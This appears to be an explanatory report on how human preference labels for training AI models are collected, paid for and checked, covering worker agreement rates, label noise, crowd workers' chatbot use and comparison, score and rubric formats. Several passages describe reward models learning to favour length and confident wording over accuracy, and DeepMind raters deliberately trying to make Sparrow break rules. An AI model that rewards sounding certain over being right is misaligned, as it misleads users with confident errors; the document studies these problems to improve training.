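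The company first invited American workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data, so it reviewed only those workers, judging them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. It guessed that people who wrote well would also judge replies well, and their writing was easier to check than their judgment. It later had about 30 regular workers, half of them from Upwork, and talked to them daily on Slack.

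Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers a piece rate, while Upwork workers could earn an hourly wage. It tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, and raised the piece rate for conversations with one kind of model after workers pointed out that it took longer to reply. Mechanical Turk workers also received frequent bonuses, but these made up for time lost to technical problems and did not depend on accuracy.

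When Anthropic checked afterwards, its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which is poor given that coin tosses would give 50%. But the company had a good reason not to select workers by agreement. It had tried having them review one another's conversations, and those who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart. Paying for agreement would have encouraged workers to ask the model easy questions.

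Some of the workers' mistakes were avoidable. They often preferred replies with broken web links, although the longer version of the instructions warned that the assistant had no internet access and often encouraged people to trust websites it had made up. Testing a link takes a few seconds, but workers on a piece rate aren't paid for that time. It is also one of the few parts of the job where anyone who makes an effort can find the correct answer, so it would suit an accuracy bonus. A requester could plant replies with dead links as gold questions and avoid testing workers on matters of taste.

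Anthropic says it got its results without sophisticated quality controls. Workers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but the company warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. One reason for caution is that the model had learned from the same kind of workers who judged it. Such a test shows that the judges like the model's replies, but they may be wrong, as Ziegler and colleagues point out about their own evaluation.

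### What the agreement rates mean

The table gives the agreement rates that the projects reported.

| Project | Workers with researchers | Workers with one another | Researchers with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019, best of four | 38–46% | 38–46% | About 60% |
| OpenAI, 2020, better of two summaries | 77% | 72% | 73% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT, 2022 | – | 73% | – |
| Anthropic, 2022, better of two replies | 63% | – | – |

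The 2019 project's results are given as ranges because its main text and appendix assign the same figures to different pairs of people. The agreement rates also look worse than they are, because two people choosing at random among four outputs would agree only 25% of the time. After a kappa-style correction for chance, agreement between researchers and workers is 0.17 to 0.28, still far below the figure of about 0.47 between researchers.

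In 2020, workers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference that could be chance. Both figures come from comparisons between summaries by a single model. Across all the training data, the estimated agreement rate was 73%, ranging from about 65% for the least skilled workers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. A requester can therefore raise the agreement rate just by choosing outputs that differ more in quality.

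An accuracy bonus is risky because the researchers agree with each other only 73% of the time. Suppose a requester pays a bonus to workers who match a researcher on at least 16 of 20 comparisons. A worker who is as good as another researcher would earn it only about a third of the time, and would miss it mostly through bad luck or honest differences of opinion. Training and feedback avoid this problem because the researcher can look at a disagreement and decide whether the worker made a mistake.

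Discussion raised agreement between researchers to about 95%. Some of the increase probably came from researchers noticing things they had missed, and some from giving way to a colleague. Taking a majority vote of three workers was cheaper and raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still usually bought one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible.

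### Why these projects cannot show what pay did

Hourly pay may not explain why OpenAI got better labels in 2020. The company also introduced batches, longer training and direct contact with workers, and asked them to choose between two outputs instead of four. It used larger models too, which produced different summaries to compare. Any of these changes could have raised agreement, and the pay in 2019 is unknown.

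Anthropic's two groups of workers come closest to a comparison of pay methods. Anthropic had similar numbers of regular workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but those on Mechanical Turk produced 80% to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week. Anthropic says that the Mechanical Turk workers tended to take on more work and that the piece rate encouraged shorter conversations. Very high-quality conversations were easier to encourage on Upwork, where Anthropic could pay by the hour. This fits Mason and Watts's finding that paying more for each task mostly increases the quantity of work. But the workers chose their own platforms, so pay may not explain the differences, and Anthropic did not report agreement rates for the two groups separately.

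In a proper test, researchers would hire and train everyone the same way, then randomly assign half to a piece rate and half to an hourly wage with similar expected earnings. They would need to compare cost per usable label as well as agreement, because the hourly group would probably produce fewer labels.

### What wrong labels cost

How much a company should spend on better labels depends on how bad labels affect the model. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured this effect with simulated workers. They trained a large reward model and treated its preferences as the correct labels. They then introduced errors into these labels, trained a smaller language model on them, and counted how often the reward model preferred the trained model's output to that of the same model without this training.

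More errors always made the result worse, but unevenly:

- When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, an extra ten points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points.
- Above 40%, an extra ten points of error lowered it by 20 to 30 points.
- At 45%, the trained model still won more than half the time.
- At 50%, when the labels contained no information, training made the model slightly worse than before.

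Under these assumptions, a requester whose labels are close to random should spend heavily to improve them, but one who has already cut the error rate to 20% gains much less from further improvement. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite earlier work in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong, so the losses are gradual over most of that range.

This may explain how Anthropic succeeded when its workers agreed with its researchers on 63% of comparisons. If each comparison had a correct answer and the researchers always chose it, the workers would have been wrong 37% of the time. If researchers and workers made mistakes equally often and independently, each group would have been wrong about 25% of the time. Either error rate leaves enough information to train on. Under the second assumption, the 72% agreement between workers in OpenAI's 2020 project implies an error rate of about 17%.

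Removing doubtful labels afterwards does not reliably help. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that filtering by confidence worked well for certain kinds of error. With real workers, Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still better than nothing, and that excluding workers with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model. Some training methods also tolerate errors better than others. *CompassDPO* was tested with up to 30% of the labels reversed.

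*CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every method in those tests got worse as errors increased, but some much less than others, and the paper's own method did best. A company can therefore sometimes make up for mediocre labels with better training, at least when the errors are random.

### Damage that an accuracy check can miss

A reward model can appear to work well even when many of its training labels are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reversed up to half the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on the altered data. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few quality checks would detect. One of the models, DeBERTa, was still more than 61% accurate with 30% of the labels reversed.

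The gap between the scores for better and worse outputs shrank much faster. For DeBERTa, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for another model, Gemma-2-2B, when about 33% were. These reward models treat the gap between two scores as the log odds that people prefer one output to the other. If 90% of labels favour an output, the gap is log(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. If a fifth of all the labels are then reversed at random, 74% still favour that output, but the gap falls to log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.0. The reward model still picks the right output, but the chatbot now gets less than half as much extra reward for producing it instead of the other one.

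Random errors also strengthened the reward models' bias towards long outputs, even though the errors themselves favoured neither long nor short ones. The correlation between an output's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were reversed. Careful labelling reduces this problem but may not remove it. When workers in OpenAI's 2020 project improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model tested this way scored it higher only 63% of the time.

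Real errors are not random, so they may do more harm than simulated ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled opinion about an output and make one up when asked. In two sets of human feedback, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent workers reversed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful.

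That is a large effect, but it doesn't show which verdicts were right. Removing workers changes whose opinions count, and losing one or two people could reverse a close vote by chance. Still, the effect suggests that a requester should ask some workers the same question twice before paying for more labels. If they contradict themselves, a bonus for matching a gold answer may teach them what the requester likes without revealing their own preferences.

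### A small trained team in 2025

A more recent project, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), used fewer workers and left most of the labelling to machines. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled data for this family of reward models over about nine months. Some of the researchers also labelled data, without extra pay. Each pair of outputs took between ten seconds and five minutes to label and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents.

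People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process selected tens of millions more. At the quoted prices, the human work would have cost less than $350,000. By the developers' own assessment, the human-checked pairs made up only a few percent of the data but accounted for most of the improvement. This supports spending money on careful checking of a small set instead of buying as many labels as possible.

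These figures don't establish how the annotators were paid. A cost per pair could come from either a piece rate or an hourly wage, and it may include more than wages. A single piece rate would be awkward because comparison times vary so much. At a flat 40 cents, a ten-second comparison would pay $144 an hour and a five-minute one $4.80, so workers would have good reason to avoid difficult pairs or rush through them.

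### Workers who use chatbots

Screening and training workers only helps if they make the judgements themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to tell human summaries from machine-written ones, they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The 46% that Mint reported appears to be the top of this range, so it would be a share of summaries, not of workers.

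In a similar test on Prolific in July 2023, 168 workers summarised scientific abstracts without being told whether they could use AI. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports that 53% of them copied and pasted text, compared with 89% in an earlier study on Mechanical Turk. The classifier flagged as machine-written 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of the others, which implies about a third overall. Some of those flags would have been wrong, and the task made it unusually tempting to use AI, since a chatbot can summarise an abstract in seconds.

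By 2026 the gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk was very wide. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes the same five-minute survey on both, limited to Americans with approval ratings above 98%. The researchers' checks flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, so a high approval rating did not keep chatbot users out. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together or were the same person.

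Answering a short survey is very different from summarising a paper, so the Prolific figures do not show that chatbot use fell between 2023 and 2026. They do suggest that choosing a platform can matter more than adjusting the pay. Mechanical Turk has since closed, but its former workers can look for similar jobs elsewhere.

None of these three studies measured chatbot use in preference labelling. It would be harder to detect there, because a worker who pastes two replies into a chatbot and asks which is better submits only a click, so there is no text to check for signs of a chatbot. Blocking copy and paste would slow this down, but a worker could still photograph the screen. Judging people by their writing, as Anthropic did in 2022, is also less informative now that a chatbot can write the worker's side of the conversation.

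Workers have more reason to use a chatbot when they are paid per task, because finishing faster raises their earnings. Under an hourly wage, a chatbot saves them effort but doesn't earn them more, unless the requester also demands a minimum speed. Asking workers to explain a few of their choices in a live conversation, as OpenAI's researchers did when they discussed disagreements by video, would be a stronger check than either way of paying. This is practical with a team of 20 but would take too long with thousands of strangers.

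## What raters of AI outputs are asked: comparisons, scores and single rules

Most of the labelling projects at OpenAI and Anthropic asked raters which output was better. To answer, a rater has to weigh accuracy, clarity, length and tone against one another, and the company never learns how they did it. A company can instead ask raters to score an output, say whether it broke one particular rule, or mark the part that is wrong.

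### One prompt, four questions

Suppose a user asks whether water boils faster high in the mountains. It does, because lower air pressure reduces its boiling point. A rater sees two answers, the first based on an example that Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) give in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*:

- Answer A: "No, water takes longer to boil at high altitude. The lower air pressure reduces its boiling point."
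- Answer B: "I think so, but I'm not certain. The boiling point is lower up there, so it probably needs less heating."

Answer A sounds sure of itself and is wrong, although its second sentence is true. Answer B is hesitant and right.

| Question | A careful rater's reply | What the company learns | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | B | B beat A, but not why or by how much | Read both and decide how much accuracy matters compared with tone |
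| How good is each, from 1 to 7? | 2 for A, 5 for B | The rough size of the gap, and whether either answer is any good | Keep a steady idea of what a 2 or a 5 means |
| Does either answer say anything false? | A does, B doesn't | One fact about each answer | Check the claims and ignore everything else |
| Which passage is wrong, and how? | A's first sentence is false | Where the error is and what kind it is | Check each sentence and decide where the error starts and ends |

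A careful rater has to find out how altitude affects boiling in all four cases. A careless rater can answer the first question in seconds by picking the answer that sounds more knowledgeable, and the label will not reveal that they skipped the check. The third question at least makes clear that the rater should check something, but its usefulness depends on the rule. For example, "Does either answer give financial advice?" is very easy to answer but would not separate A from B.

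### When scores and comparisons disagree

If scores and comparisons measured the same thing, an answer with a higher score would also win the comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the answers in pairs and either chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' labels for each item and checked whether the scores and the choices gave the same result:

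- For 40.6% of pairs, they did.
- For 45.0%, one format produced a winner and the other a tie.
- For 14.2%, the two formats produced opposite winners.

Outright reversals were therefore fairly rare. Agreement between the two formats was still poor. They would have agreed on about 33% of pairs by chance, given how often each produced a tie or a win, so kappa is only about 0.11. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

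It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the format, because different people did the scoring and the comparing, and people using the same format also disagreed. A fourth worker's choice between a pair matched the other three workers' combined choice only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". The study didn't have a new group of workers repeat the same format, which would have given a baseline. Bansal and colleagues repeated the analysis with different sets of three workers and got similar results, but they drew each set from the same four people per item, so any two sets shared at least two people.

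Workers also scored both answers in a pair side by side. The winners implied by these scores conflicted with those implied by the separate scores 58% of the time. Seeing the alternative may therefore matter as much as whether the worker gives a score or picks a winner, though the workers may just have been inconsistent.

Another weakness of scores is that people use the scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) describes a project that collected aesthetic judgements as both scores and comparisons. One rater gave the lowest or highest possible score to 10% of items, while another did so for 81%, and raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. If a generous rater scores one answer and a strict rater scores the other, the worse answer can come out ahead. A comparison avoids this because the same person judges both. Raters who compared items also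 agreed more closely with the group's overall ranking (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than those who gave scores (0.71 to 0.87). This is evidence that comparisons are more reliable for matters of taste, but not that they are more valid.

The format can also affect whether training seems to have worked. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both produced by an AI model, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a rival model's, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on scores. A company that trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate how good that format is.

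### One rule at a time

DeepMind broke the question into much smaller parts for Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. A rater received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then said whether it had. In a separate task, raters also chose the best overall reply from several.

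To find out whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot. In half, raters tried to make it break a specific rule. In the other half, they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples. Two raters then judged each conversation against each rule. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

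Labels for specific rules were also more useful for training. A model that learned to judge each rule separately ranked a conversation that broke a rule above one that didn't in 85% of cases, compared with 77% for a model that learned only whether a conversation was safe. With half the data, the first model reached 81%. Glaese and colleagues trained the two models somewhat differently, so some of the gain may not come from the rules.

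A single rule is quick to judge, but checking a conversation against every rule takes many judgements. DeepMind limited each rater to five rules per conversation to avoid fatigue, so a complete check of all 23 rules takes five raters. It normally checked only the rule that the rater had been trying to break. Checking more rules also produces more false alarms. If raters wrongly report a violation 2% of the time for each rule, and these errors are independent, 37% of conversations that break no rules will still fail at least one of the 23 checks.

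A list of specific rules also misses some harms. In at least 19 of 566 conversations in which raters tried to get the AI to break the general rule, they found harms that none of the specific rules covered. But these raters seldom tried to get financial advice, even though it was on their list of examples. A company could use the general rule to discover new rules and the specific rules to collect enough examples of each violation.

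Some faults appear only across many conversations. If a chatbot never insults women scientists but hardly ever mentions one when users ask about notable scientists, each reply would pass a rule against stereotypes. Sparrow's training reduced rule-breaking, but the trained model relied slightly more on stereotypes in some tests of its overall behaviour.

### Marking the faulty passage

When a rater reports a broken rule, the company learns that something is wrong with an answer, but not where. Wu and colleagues gave workers source passages to check answers against. The workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and false or unverifiable claims, and noted missing information. For comparison, the same group also judged every pair among four answers to each question.

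Marking and comparing each took about six minutes per question, and the researchers conclude that marking costs no more. But in that time workers compared four answers and marked only one. Workers who marked an answer also had to write a corrected version, which may explain some of the difference. The reference answers averaged about 65 words, so marking a report of several thousand words would be a much bigger job.

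Much of the extra detail was unreliable. When two workers marked the same 300 answers, they seldom agreed on where an error began and ended. In the boiling example, one might mark "takes longer" and another the whole sentence. The workers agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim, so the researchers trained their factual reward model on whole sentences. Workers also agreed more on each kind of error than on which answer was better.

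The marks seem to have been easier for a reward model to learn from. The reward model trained to judge completeness picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, while the one trained on overall choices picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. The final language models were closer. Workers judged the model trained on marked passages better overall on 61 of 200 test questions (30.5%), worse on 49 (24.5%) and equal on the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

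The model trained on marks also made fewer errors of each kind and gave the more complete answer twice as often as the other model. However, the same workers looked for those errors using the same procedure that had produced the training data. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that this could favour the model trained on marks. The overall comparison should have favoured the other model for the same reason, so the small lead that the model trained on marks had there is somewhat encouraging.

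### Errors that confident wording hides

All of this assumes that raters notice errors when asked about them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that they often don't. The researchers told models to write answers in different styles. They then asked workers recruited through Prolific, who did not know about these instructions, to mark, yes or no, whether the answers contained various kinds of error. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves.

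| Style the model was told to use | Answers with factual errors, according to workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No particular style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the workers found the fewest. Even if every error the workers reported was real, they caught about one in eleven of the errors in the assertive answers, compared with more than half in the cautious ones. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked only about 300 answers across five styles and were testing their own hypothesis. But these limitations can't explain the wide gap between the workers' error rate of 2.2% for assertive answers and the researchers' rate of 24.6%.

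Carelessness also doesn't explain well why the workers missed most of the errors, since they were attentive and reasonably consistent. The researchers had planted some answers to a different prompt, and in an earlier round with a similar set-up, workers rated these lower than the genuine answer over 97% of the time. Workers also agreed fairly well about factual errors, at 0.64 after correcting for chance.

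The planted answers also show that a yes-or-no question does not fully isolate one quality. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but were also more likely to call them factually wrong, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it. If they are right, a company that replaces "Which is better?" with seven separate questions may get seven answers that all reflect the same first impression.

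Overall judgements were even more vulnerable. In another part of the study, different workers scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors much less. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68. A reward model trained on such scores could learn to value sounding certain over being right, and Hosking and colleagues found tentative signs of this in one model trained on human preferences.

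Lack of time probably makes the problem worse. The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned 60 pence for checking two answers for every kind of error, and typical earnings of more than £13 an hour imply that this took less than three minutes. Looking up another claim would have lowered their hourly pay. But the researchers did not vary the time or the pay, so the study doesn't establish how many more errors a slower check would have found. Researchers could test this by adapting Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment, planting factual errors and paying some workers a bonus for finding them.

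Collecting more hurried judgements would not help, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most raters make. A better remedy is to make checking easier. Wu and colleagues gave workers the passages they needed, and Sparrow's raters could see the search results behind an answer. This saves raters from searching, but it changes the question slightly, because a rater who reads only the supplied source can judge whether it supports a claim but not whether the claim is true.

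### Checklists and overall choices

Companies and researchers have recently started using rubrics, which are checklists of criteria on which a rater or an AI model awards points. A rubric for the boiling question might give three points for saying that water boils sooner and two for mentioning air pressure, and subtract two for any false statement. A rubric splits the judgement into parts, as Sparrow's rules did, but the criteria can differ for every prompt.

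*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with overall choices, using 51 lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. For each task, the researchers told an AI model to write excellent, good and intermediate responses. Each lawyer alternated between the two formats, scoring the three responses to one task with a rubric written by legal experts, then comparing each pair of responses to the next task.

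Lawyers picked the version that was meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. When they scored with a rubric, that version came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

The apparent advantage of overall choices may partly reflect length, because the version meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. When the researchers rewrote the worse version to make it longer than the excellent one and had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, the excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

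Yang and colleagues separate length from everything else with a simple model. Let Q be the advantage that the excellent version has for other reasons, and L the advantage of being longer:

- before the rewrite, win rate = 50% + Q + L
- after the rewrite, win rate = 50% + Q − L

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives Q = 7.0 and L = 13.3 percentage points. With length balanced, lawyers would have chosen the excellent version about 57% of the time, a little above the rubric's 54.2%. This comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different sets of pairs and length may have raised the rubric scores too. The model also assumes that the rewrite changed only length, but the longer text may have contained useful analysis. Lawyers did not choose on length alone, because they would then have chosen the intended version almost every time in the original comparisons.

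The rubrics may also have measured something other than excellence, which Yang and colleagues defined by qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. About three-quarters of the comparisons between versions on individual criteria were ties. If a rubric mostly checks whether a document covers the necessary points, and all three versions do, equal scores are correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these rubrics missed the differences between versions, but weaker evidence that rubrics written to detect those differences would miss them too.

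Yang and colleagues did not train any models on their labels, but they cite a 2025 study in which models trained with checklists followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. Checklists suit instruction-following because people can usually say in advance what following an instruction involves, whereas it is harder to specify what would make a legal argument persuasive.

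One way around this is to learn the criteria from people's choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a system trained to write rubrics for judging long research reports. Three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The system correctly predicted 65.7% of their preferences on new pairs.

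The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any such system. That is too low if the correct label is the majority's choice. If each expert is right 83% of the time and their errors are independent, two experts agree about 72% of the time, but a majority of three is right about 92% of the time, so a perfect rubric would match the majority on about 92% of pairs. There may therefore be more room for improvement than the paper suggests.

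*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compares people and AI models that judged either overall quality or separate criteria. Agreement was higher when the AI models judged overall quality and people judged separate criteria than when the roles were reversed. The difference was large in one of three sets of results and almost zero in the other two. A company that gives an AI model a checklist therefore cannot assume that it will reproduce the overall judgement of a person without one.

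### Who decides what matters

One argument for asking raters for a single overall choice is that it is quick and lets them take a lot into account. An experienced lawyer may recognise a persuasive argument without being able to list what makes it persuasive. Raters can also penalise faults that nobody foresaw, such as the harms that Sparrow's specific rules did not cover. The company doesn't have to decide how to weigh factual errors against clarity, because the rater does so case by case.

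An overall preference doesn't show how raters weighed an answer's qualities, which is the case for asking about each one separately. If raters prefer an answer that contains an error, the company can't tell whether they missed the error or thought it unimportant. A narrower question is also easier to check with gold questions, since an answer either contains a planted error or doesn't. Separate labels also let the company change how much each quality counts without paying for new labels. When Wu and colleagues halved the weight on relevance in training, their model's answers became about 46% longer, and the share of sentences their reward model judged factually sound rose from 76% to 86%.

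The same experiment shows the danger of omitting a criterion. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and the model copied large amounts of text from its sources. Raters who make an overall choice can reject such answers, though the workers in OpenAI's 2019 project preferred summaries that copied.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the extra information in an overall choice, which a checklist misses, is expertise that is hard to put into words or a liking for length and confidence. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study probably showed some of each. A checklist loses the most valuable part of the label if the extra information is mostly expertise, but if it is mostly style, the checklist keeps it out of the reward model, provided that raters apply each criterion on its merits.

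A company can also use both formats, one after the other. In Hosking and colleagues' study, some workers checked an answer against a list of errors before giving it an overall score. Their scores tracked the errors more closely than those of workers who had not seen the list. Asking "Is anything here false?" before "Which is better?" would direct raters' attention to accuracy and still leave the overall judgement to them, but it would also make them less likely to consider anything the first question didn't cover.

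### An experiment to choose between them

The right format depends on the use, so a company would have to test it on its own task. Suppose it wants a chatbot to answer factual questions about health. It could proceed as follows:

1. Take questions whose answers experts have verified. For each, write a correct and an incorrect answer, and a confident and a hesitant version of both.
2. Show raters pairs in which the correct answer is confident and the incorrect one hesitant, and other pairs in which the styles are swapped.
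3. Assign raters from one pool at random to make an overall choice, fill in a checklist, or check for errors and then choose. Pay everyone by the hour, and give some raters two minutes per pair and others ten.
4. Spend the same amount on labels in each format, train a reward model on each set, and use it to train a chatbot. Have experts fact-check the chatbots' answers to new questions without using any of the three formats.

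Yang and colleagues' equations can then separate the effect of accuracy from that of style. Suppose raters making overall choices pick the correct answer 90% of the time when it sounds confident and 40% when it sounds hesitant. The advantage of being correct is then 15 percentage points, and the advantage of sounding confident is 25. If raters using the checklist pick the correct answer 80% and 70% of the time, those advantages are 25 points and 5. The checklist would be the better choice here, although raters making overall choices did better on the easier pairs, where the correct answer sounded confident.

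Comparing the time limits would show whether the format was the problem. If overall choices do as well as the checklist when raters have ten minutes, the company can keep the simple question and pay for more time. If raters with ten minutes still prefer the confident wrong answer, the company should try supplying sources or hiring people who know the subject.

The test is harder to run for work that has no answer key. A law firm might judge briefs by whether they won, but Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose because of the facts or the judge. The firm could still swap the length or tone of two briefs and see how often its lawyers change which one they prefer. That would measure how much style affects their choices, but not which brief was better.
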